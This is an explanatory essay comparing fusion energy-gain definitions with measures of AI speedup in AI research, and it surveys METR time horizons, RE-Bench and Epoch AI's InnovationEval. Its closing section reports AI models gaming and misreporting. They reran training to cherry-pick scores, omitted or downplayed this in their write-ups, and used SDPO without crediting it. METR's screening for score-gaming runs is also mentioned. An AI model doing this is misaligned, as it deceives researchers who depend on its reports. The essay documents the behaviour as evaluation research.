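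An unsigned note, *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, objects that this changed a definition laser-fusion researchers had used for 40 years. It traces the comparison with laser energy to the 1972 *Nature* paper that first described laser fusion. It also cites Livermore's own publications, including a 2007 report in which Ed Moses, the head of the project, described scientific breakeven as producing more energy than the laser pulse contains. By that definition, the 2013 shot fell short by a factor of about 125.

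The dispute was over whether a new achievement could take the name of an older and much harder one, and the note's argument on that point is strong. The result was still valuable because it showed that the fuel was releasing more energy than it had received, which has to happen long before a whole target can break even. Livermore's physicists accurately called this "fuel gain" when they published the result in *Nature* in 2014.

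Fuel gain and scientific gain are still easy to confuse. In 2024, physicists at the University of Rochester published the first fuel gain for a method that points the laser straight at the capsule. They divided the fusion energy by the heat in the fuel's hot center, which is yet another denominator. The scientific gain was about 0.02.

### Two definitions of ignition

The National Ignition Facility's shot of August 8, 2021 released 1.3 megajoules, more than seven times its best result from earlier that year. The shot counted as ignition under some definitions but not others.

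The National Academies' definition of ignition came from a 1997 review of the government's laser-fusion program by their National Research Council. The shot, with a gain of about 0.7, did not meet it. Livermore's physicists used a definition based on what happens inside the fuel, which the shot did meet, and they titled their technical report "Lawson criterion for ignition exceeded in an inertial fusion experiment".

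The physical definition has versions of its own. In their first paper, Wurzel and Hsu derived an ideal threshold, at which all the energy of the helium nuclei equals the heat in the fuel's hot center. Their 2025 update uses a stricter test:

½ × θ × (helium energy ÷ heat in the hot center) ≥ 1.4

Here θ is the share of the helium energy that stays in the hot center, about 0.93 at Livermore. The formula includes a factor of one half because only about half of the helium energy has arrived when the reactions peak. The helium energy must therefore be at least 2 × 1.4 ÷ 0.93, or about three, times the heat in the hot center. Wurzel and Hsu count the August shot as ignited by this stricter test too.

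Both definitions are useful. The physical one identifies the point where the burn starts to spread, but applying it requires inferring conditions inside a hot center that lasted less than a tenth of a nanosecond. The 1997 definition doesn't describe how the fuel burns, but it requires only two energy measurements, and it gave outsiders a published threshold that Livermore couldn't adjust after seeing the result.

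The December 2022 shot ended the argument by passing both tests. This took some luck as well as skill, since a shot that September had reached a gain of only 0.59. Later gains varied widely, from 1.26 in one October 2023 shot to the record of 4.13 in April 2025. When Wurzel and Hsu updated their tables in August 2025, Livermore had published peer-reviewed details of only the first of its eight shots above breakeven.

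### ITER: 50 megawatts in, 500 out

ITER's designers want its plasma to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a scientific gain of 10. Krivit (2018) accepts that the project's formal objective stated this accurately, but shorter versions misstated it. ITER's website once gave the goal as delivering "ten times the power it consumes", according to a passage copied out by Rezwan, a fusion forum member. New Energy Times' *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives* quotes 2008 training material for ITER's communications staff, which said that ten times as much energy would come out as went in.

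The claim spread to people who decide funding. At a congressional hearing in 2014, Representative Eric Swalwell said ITER was designed to produce at least ten times the energy it consumes. WHYY's *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step* reports that a member of ITER's governing body, who was testifying at the hearing, didn't correct a statement like this. Krivit (2019) found that the European Parliament's research service had similarly promised "a ten-fold return on energy".

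The 50 megawatts is heat that reaches the plasma, and producing it takes about 150 megawatts of electricity. ITER also needs power for its magnets, pumps and refrigerators. Daniel Jassby, a former Princeton fusion physicist, told Krivit that the total would be about 300 megawatts while the plasma is producing fusion power. The ratio then depends on what is counted:

| Calculation | Power in | Power out | Ratio |
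|---|---|---|---|
| ITER's target | 50 MW of heating | 500 MW of heat | 10 |
| Krivit, counting heat | 300 MW of electricity | 500 MW of heat | 1.7 |
| Mark Henderson, an ITER physicist | 150 MW of electricity, for heating only | about 150 MW of electricity, if ITER had turbines | 1 |
| Krivit, counting electricity | 300 MW of electricity | 200 MW of electricity, if ITER had turbines | 0.67 |

*ITER's net loss* (Krivit, 2023), a letter to Physics Today, put the shortfall at 80 megawatts or more. The ratio of 1.7 in Krivit's figures is a wall-plug gain, so if ITER works as planned and Jassby's estimate is right, ITER will easily pass Wurzel and Hsu's "Kitty Hawk" test, which Krivit doesn't mention, but will still be unable to power itself.

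ITER's staff disputed Krivit's view of who was to blame more than his arithmetic. Henderson told WHYY that people had misinterpreted the figure and that nobody had set out to mislead them. Laban Coblentz, ITER's head of communications, said there had been no "gigantic public deception". He argued that people who knew of the project correctly understood that it was meant to show fusion was feasible. Michel Claessens, who held the job before him, called the tenfold figure "a good selling argument" and said that correcting the website had taken several years.

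The evidence for confusion is stronger than the evidence for deceit. Neil Calder, ITER's spokesman when the training material appeared, later told Krivit that senior staff had advised him that the reactor would consume 50 megawatts. Claessens also hadn't known that the 50 megawatts was heat. Still, an error that makes a project look better tends to survive longer than one that makes it look worse. This one made ITER look six times better than it is, and it took an outsider to get it corrected.

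By November 2021, the ITER Organization had confirmed that its reactor was not designed to produce net power, according to *ITER Organization Concedes Reactor Is Not Designed for Net Power Production* (Krivit, 2021). Its FAQs now state that the reactor won't generate electricity and that a commercial plant would have to count all the power its site consumes. But they still describe the 50 megawatts as power "injected in the systems that heat the plasma", which literally means the 150 megawatts of electricity the heaters draw, not the 50 megawatts of heat they deliver. ITER won't start using deuterium-tritium fuel until 2039, so nobody will know before then whether it reaches its target by any measure.

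### What private companies promise

Some companies have learned from ITER's trouble. Proxima Fusion, a German company, is designing a machine called Alpha to reach a gain above one. *Talking About Q>1* (2025) specifies that this means scientific gain, measured over a representative period of steady operation. The measure excludes startup, shutdown, and the power used for magnets and cooling. The company says it uses the phrase "more energy than it consumes" only for a whole power plant. It also warns that the gain doesn't show how long the plasma can be sustained.

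This definition is unusually complete, though a headline could easily shorten one of the phrases Proxima recommends, "net energy gain from fusion reactions", to "net energy gain". Pacific Fusion's "net facility gain" has a wider boundary, but the name still implies more than the test covers.

Other companies announce records in measures less closely tied to energy gain. In August 2026, Fuse Energy Technologies reported 1.27 trillion neutrons from a single shot, the most by any commercial fusion company (Proctor, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, 2026). Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot released less than four joules, about enough to lift an apple four meters. The claim is accurate, but it covers only commercial companies and so excludes the best-performing machines, such as Livermore's, which produced almost a million times as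 many neutrons in a December 2022 shot.

In June 2026, the Canadian company General Fusion described an electron temperature of 1 keV as a key milestone for LM26, a machine that heats plasma by squeezing it (General Fusion, 2026). On October 8 it announced a "world first" for passing 1 keV, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Electrons in the T-3 tokamak had reached that temperature in 1969, and later tokamaks have heated nuclei to more than 40 keV.

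The result is more impressive for General Fusion's method than this comparison suggests. In a 2018 experiment, the company used explosives to crush a plasma in 139 millionths of a second. The electrons lost their heat in about 50 millionths, so squeezing them didn't make them hotter, and the nuclei warmed only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV. Getting past 1 keV is therefore good evidence that the company has made progress on a problem it couldn't solve with its earlier machine. But it is very weak evidence about how close the company is to breakeven, which also depends on density and confinement time.

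### How the measures have fared

| Measure | What went wrong | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | Harwell took ZETA's neutrons for thermonuclear ones | Well, where other tests show what produced the neutrons |
| Temperature | Early indirect readings were unreliable | Well since laser measurements, but it doesn't measure gain |
| Triple product | TFTR holds the tokamak record with a quarter of JET's gain | Well for comparing plasmas at suitable temperatures, but only before ignition |
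| Extrapolated gain | JT-60's 1.25 sounded like breakeven | Poorly, because nobody tested it with tritium |
| Scientific gain | Reports on Livermore changed the denominator, and the public took ITER's heating power for its total consumption | Well as a measurement, but badly in public |
| Wall-plug gain | Laboratories seldom published it, and estimates differ on what to include | Best for showing how far a machine is from useful power, but poor for tracking the physics |

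Neutron counts and temperatures became trustworthy when physicists found ways to rule out other explanations. That took new instruments and, in T-3's case, a rival team to operate them. Only a clearer description of the input could have prevented the misunderstanding about ITER, because it didn't come from a measurement error.

The triple product is useful for tracking progress over the long period before breakeven, when there are no visible successes, but it can mislead badly near breakeven. One of Livermore's 2017 shots had a slightly higher triple product than the August 2021 shot but released only 4% as much energy. The 2017 fuel was at 4.5 keV and didn't ignite, while the 2021 fuel reached 10.9 keV and did.

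Scientific gain has worked best of the measures that physicists use to compare experiments. Both energies in the ratio are measurable, and researchers had published the threshold decades before anyone reached it, so people noticed when somebody tried to move it. Its weakness is that most people take "energy in" to mean whatever the machine draws from the grid. Wall-plug gain matches that meaning much better, but it would have been a poor guide for Livermore's physicists, because their largest advance barely changed it. Laboratories could prevent most of the confusion by publishing both numbers for every record. People can easily forget to ask for the second one, and JET's record was 17 years old when Krivit wrote to the press office about the machine's electricity use.

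## Four different quantities called speedup

The four fusion gains have separate names, though people still confuse them. People who study AI research often use one word, "speedup" or "uplift", for four quantities that can differ severalfold within the same company.

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Speedup on a task | The time one defined piece of work takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI |
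| Labor uplift | What researchers achieve with AI, expressed as how much faster they would have to work to achieve it without AI |
| Faster discovery of compute multipliers | How quickly a company finds ways to train an equally good model with less computing power, with and without AI |
| Faster overall progress | How quickly a company's best models improve, with and without AI |

Suppose coding agents let a company's researchers write code ten times as fast. The researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half. Under assumptions that several forecasters share, the labor uplift is about 3.2, the company finds compute multipliers about 1.8 times as fast, and its models improve about 1.5 times as fast. The company could announce any of these three numbers, or the 10 for coding, as its speedup.

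### From one task to a researcher's week

Speedup on a task is the easiest to measure, because an experimenter can give everybody the same task. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, did this in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two models from the AI company Anthropic. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster either would make somebody who works without AI.

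Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out what a speedup on part of a job does for the whole job. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speedup is

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

At the hypothetical company, p is one half and s is 10, so S is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Making the agents a thousand times as fast would raise S only to just under 2, because the untouched half of the work would still take as long as before. Extending the tenfold speedup to 90% of the work would raise S to 5.3.

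Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. But when coding gets faster, researchers write more code. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, examines how the overall gain depends on whether the share of time spent on a task is measured before or after people start using AI. Suppose researchers still spend half their week on code but now produce ten times as much code. Doing one new week's work without AI would take 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 weeks. So "ten times faster on half the work" means a speedup of 1.8 if it describes the old week and 5.5 if it describes the new one.

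Neither figure measures the gain in research. The first leaves out useful work that people can now afford to do. The second values every new script at what it would have cost to write by hand, even if nobody would have bothered. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive an inequality for this:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

"Cadillac tasks" are new work on which the measured uplift is far larger than the gain in value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, uplift in value is the figure that matters for policy, but existing estimates typically measure one of the other three quantities.

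Calculating uplift in value requires a rule for how code and other work combine into research. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. With code and other work weighted equally,

research output = code^½ × other work^½

Ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much research. The labor uplift is also 3.2, because people who did everything 3.2 times as fast without AI would produce 3.2 times as much of both inputs. But they would write much less code than people with agents do, as a reply on Redwood Research's blog points out, and spend the time on other work.

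Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "serial labor acceleration" as the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up for the company to be just as happy without AI. The article distinguishes this from having several times as many employees, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order. Ajeya Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

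When AI speeds up only a small part of the work, even a large speedup has little effect on output. METR (2026) discusses an estimate that using Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Weighted by a share of 0.11, this becomes an output gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks even that is probably too high, because the tasks people bring to Claude may not be typical of the broader kind of work they represent.

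### From faster researchers to better models

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, so faster researchers don't necessarily make discoveries proportionally faster. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains, researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. If labor and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, are equally important, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

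pace of discovery = labor^½ × experiment compute^½

With experiment compute unchanged, discovery speeds up by the square root of the labor uplift, so researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of discovery. At the hypothetical company, the labor uplift of 3.2 makes discovery 1.8 times as fast.

The Cobb-Douglas function lets researchers make up for scarce computing power, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. In the opposite limiting case, which economists call Leontief production, the inputs can't replace each other at all:

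pace of discovery = the smaller of labor and experiment compute

A company that already keeps all its chips busy would then gain nothing from faster researchers, however large the labor uplift. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. Similarly, Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they wouldn't have had an atomic bomb in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for the uranium and plutonium.

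Between these cases is a family of functions with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for Leontief. At σ = ½, with equal weights, the CES function takes the same form as Amdahl's law:

pace of discovery = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ labor + ½ ÷ experiment compute)

With experiment compute fixed at 1, a tenfold labor uplift makes discovery 1.8 times as fast, and no labor uplift could make it more than twice as fast. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same tenfold uplift makes discovery 3.2 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks Cobb-Douglas is the better approximation as long as labor and compute grow less than about thirtyfold, but says the relationship could be quite different beyond that.

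Discovering compute multipliers faster is still not the same as improving models faster, because companies also improve models by spending more on training. Epoch AI explains the usual way to combine the two:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much, its effective compute quadruples. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add up. Let f be the share of progress that comes from better software, meaning algorithms and data, and let m be how many times faster the company now finds software improvements. If training compute keeps growing as before,

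overall pace = f × m + (1 − f)

Redwood Research puts f at about two thirds. With m at 1.8, the hypothetical company's models improve 1.5 times as fast. The results change considerably if the assumptions about bottlenecks change:

| | Researchers keep their old mix of work | Cobb-Douglas at both steps | Experiment compute is a strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup on coding | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Labor uplift | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
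| Discovery of compute multipliers | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Overall progress | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |

### How much labor uplift it takes to double progress

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) works through these steps in reverse. She was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as in the year before. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, asked how much AI would have to speed up researchers to cause such a doubling.

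She estimates that compute multipliers would have to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Setting the overall pace to 2 in the formula above gives

m = 1 + 1 ÷ f

If software accounts for two thirds of progress, m is 2.5, and if it accounts for half, m is 3. Cotra's range therefore corresponds to a software share between a half and two thirds. m is more than 2 because growth in training compute doesn't accelerate, so software progress has to speed up more to compensate.

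This step holds up fairly well under other assumptions. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improvements cut the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, says compute is tripling each year. If training compute grows at that rate, Epoch AI's best guess makes software 68% of progress and m about 2.5. Across the interval, m ranges from 3.6 (twofold) to 2.3 (fiftyfold).

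A more serious difficulty is that software and training compute may not be separable. Epoch AI describes an experiment on the switch from LSTMs, an older language model design, to transformers, which replaced them. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress could therefore come from using existing ideas at a larger scale, and faster researchers wouldn't speed up that part. If only a third of progress depends on the pace of research, m has to be 4.

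Cotra then weights labor and experiment compute equally, so the required labor uplift is the square of m. An m of 2.5 requires a labor uplift of about 6, and an m of 3 requires 9. Because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how much of it AI caused, she widens the range for m to between 2 and 3, which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

The result depends more on the weight given to labor. Redwood Research prefers exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute, and considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the labor uplift needed to double overall progress.

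| Exponent on labor | Software is 1/3 of progress | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 102 | 39 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.55 | 12 | 7.4 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Anthropic once gave a much higher figure than Cotra's. In the spring of 2026, when its staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research doubts that a labor uplift of 40 is necessary, and the table reaches that level only when labor has an exponent of about 0.3. But the staff survey may not have measured labor uplift, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

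All these calculations also keep experiment compute on its previous trend. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more compute. If it doubles experiment compute relative to that trend, the required labor uplift falls from 6.3 to 3.1, with equal weights and m at 2.5.

Cotra's last adjustment raises the required uplift to perhaps 10. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so each new compute multiplier takes more work than the last. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. A company that finds ideas faster also runs out of easy ones faster, but it keeps hiring at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, though it is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

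An uplift of 10 may be too low. Suppose maintaining the same pace takes twice as much research effort each time efficiency doubles. This is in the middle of the published estimates, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain. A company moving 2.5 times as fast doubles efficiency 2.5 times in the period the old pace would have taken to double it once. The extra 1.5 doublings raise the necessary effort by a factor of 2.8. If only labor can supply that effort, the square-root rule means labor must increase by a factor of 8, which raises the required labor uplift from about 6 to 50. At Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, this increase would take less than four months. An uplift of 10 could still be enough if ideas get harder to find more slowly than this, or if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

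### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known figures on AI-assisted research are about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the lines of code the company's engineers merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Fortune (2026) wrote that engineers were "shipping" eight times as much code, but merging code only adds it to the company's codebase.

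METR (2026) warns that code production is hard to translate into research productivity, but Thomas Kwa attempted an estimate. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labor uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that this estimate barely changes with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other research work. At σ = ½, code replaces other work poorly, so researchers shift their time toward the bottleneck. They would then have to write code 23 times as fast to merge eight times as much of it, and the labor uplift would be 2.75. At σ = 3, code replaces other work easily, so researchers spend 95% of their time on code. They would then have to write it only about four times as fast to merge eight times as much, and the uplift would be 3.1.

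This stability is partly a coincidence. For small changes around σ = 1, the effect on the uplift is proportional to

(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M

where M is the increase in code. This equals zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. A twofold or fiftyfold increase in code would leave much more room for disagreement.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa uses one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he says he is quite unsure. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, the uplift is the cube root of 8, which is exactly 2. Kwa's conclusion that all the models imply an uplift above 2 therefore depends on a number nobody outside Anthropic can check.

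The eightfold figure may also overstate the increase in useful code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same functions, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Allowing also for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code lowers the estimated labor uplift to about 2. But he doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output per person still rose from 2.5 times its old level then to 8 times in mid-2026.

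Some new code also has little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. One colleague objected to his conclusion on these grounds, arguing that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6. Other readers replied that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code, which may be good for business without advancing research. One developer wrote that good product ideas had become the bottleneck, because agents made ideas easier to test but the developer's team found good ones about as often as before.

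The replies also exposed a weakness in the economic argument. If code and other work were needed in fixed proportions, sensible researchers who used to spend half their time coding would never produce more than twice as much code. Kwa treats the eightfold increase as evidence that code isn't so strictly limited by other work. Line counts can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that people are writing too much code, perhaps because it has become more fun, as Kwa himself suggests.

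Kwa's central estimate is a labor uplift of about 2.5, which he says would be higher if AI also helps with work other than coding. Using Redwood Research's exponents, he converts the simpler figure of 2.8 into a "research and development uplift" of 1.77. He says a labor uplift of about 3.5 would be needed to reach the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold. But Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of progress, while Kwa's conversion stops at the discovery of compute multipliers. Adding the step for training compute lowers 1.77 to 1.5 and raises the labor uplift needed for a doubling from 3.5 to 5.3.

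In November 2026, OpenAI reported that lines of code changed per contributor had risen about 7.5-fold. Kwa's method converts this to a labor uplift of about 2.7, subject to the same doubts. Another reason for caution is that experiments per researcher nearly leveled off in OpenAI's charts while code kept rising, as Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but so could a shift to larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case research might be accelerating despite the flat count.

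Outside AI companies, too, the amount of code has grown much faster than the number of finished products. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses evidence that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on software releases on GitHub.

Epoch AI measured output in hours of human work instead of lines of code. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex repository. By their estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This method corrects for padded code, but it measures uplift on new tasks, because it counts the time each change would have taken by hand. By Cunningham and Whitfill's inequality, the gain in value is no larger than this uplift and could be much smaller.

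### Where the fusion comparison fails

Physicists measure both energy input and energy output in joules. AI research has no such common unit, and the closest thing to one is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines the effective-compute distance between two models as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt.

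It is hard to decide when one model matches another. No single benchmark works for models of very different ability, and the traditional measure, how well a model predicts text, misses improvements from later stages of training. METR settled on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Epoch AI's 80% interval for a year of software progress runs from 2x to 50x, whereas Livermore's physicists could state the energy from their December 2022 fusion shot to within about 5%.

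An AI company uses each model to help build the next. Fusion has feedback too, since burning fuel heats itself, but a shot doesn't improve the laser for the next one. A labor uplift measured in October may therefore be out of date by the time it is published, while the gain from the December 2022 shot remains 1.5. According to Epoch AI, fully automated research could keep accelerating on its own if doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

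AI researchers also can't easily remeasure the baseline. Once a company has reorganized its work around agents, a week without them would measure how badly the new organization copes rather than how well the old one worked. Kwa notes that METR could no longer run a randomized trial against developers working without AI, because too many of them preferred to keep using it. METR's study of Fable 5 instead used an older AI model, Opus 4.6, as the baseline. If the next model were 1.8 times as fast again, the combined speedup over Opus 4.6 would be 3.2 on that one task, but nobody would know how much faster that was than working without AI.

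## Demonstrations: what benchmarks and autonomous research runs show

Evaluators can't rerun a company's research without AI, but they can give people and AI agents the same task under the same conditions and compare the results. Much of the published evidence on whether AI can do AI research comes from these tests. Agents now do very well on research tasks with a clear score, but in 2026 they failed two tests that required them to carry out a whole research project.

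### How a demonstration is built

The designer of such a test has to choose a task, a scoring method, a human comparison group and a budget. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, found with models from 2024 that the time budget can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. Its seven tasks are research-engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains AI models. Agents and experts all start with a working solution, a machine with up to six GPUs and a way to check their score. For the comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

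The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, and on one task both AI models beat all nine experts who tried it. Wijk and colleagues compared the best result from each set of attempts, for both people and agents. Picking the best was easy because every attempt had a score. In ordinary research, somebody has to work out which result to believe. That took five days in the earlier example of the twelve agents.

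Other early benchmarks are similar. MLE-bench tests agents on 75 data-science contests from Kaggle and compares their scores with the human leaderboards. OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published machine learning papers from scratch. A failure on any of these tests is weaker evidence than a success, because the same model might succeed with a larger budget or better software around it.

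### Time horizons

A time horizon reduces a model's results on many tasks to one number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the AI model six attempts at each task, and reviewers check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. METR then fits a curve, which can take this form:

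chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people in the comparison are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract, and METR thinks someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

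Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with the seven months METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. Horizons roughly triple in a year at the older rate and grow tenfold at the newer one.

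A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, and someone has to find out which attempts failed, so the horizon doesn't mean that a researcher saves 27 hours. The model succeeds reliably only on much shorter tasks. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

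METR needed harder tasks because the best models had solved most of the old ones, which made individual estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The next month, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) took this as a sign that her forecast was much too low. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

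OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that its estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated suspect runs. According to R&D World, discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours (under two working days) to 11,400 hours (more than five working years). METR said that none of its figures for the model was a robust measurement.

The trend in METR's time horizons is much firmer than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis included people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter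 than they are.

Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, AI ability may not be improving steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

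METR's November tests also covered work that can't be scored as simply pass or fail. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. The models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research involves judging arguments and deciding what is worth measuring, so being very good at optimization may not be enough to run a project.

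### InnovationEval: trying to match a human discovery

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a complete project, from the first idea to the finished result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to be more useful.

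For comparison, Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars. The result is the share of SDPO's gain that the agent achieved:

share of gain = (agent's score − old method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − old method's score)

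On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules. As with energy gain in fusion, the result depended on what the measurement included. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

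Both models also overstated what they had done. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training results vary randomly, so this can make a useless method look good. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's mean score. Both models acknowledged this in their working notes. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

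The two write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had contributed very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. As with ZETA's neutrons, the number was real, but somebody had to find out what had produced it. Owen and Bye point out that an AI researcher is worth much less if people have to check everything it reports.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorized it. They no longer had to invent anything, but they still didn't fully solve the task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, though the model had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of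 the paper. Lack of ideas was therefore not the only obstacle, because these models also had trouble making a known idea work.

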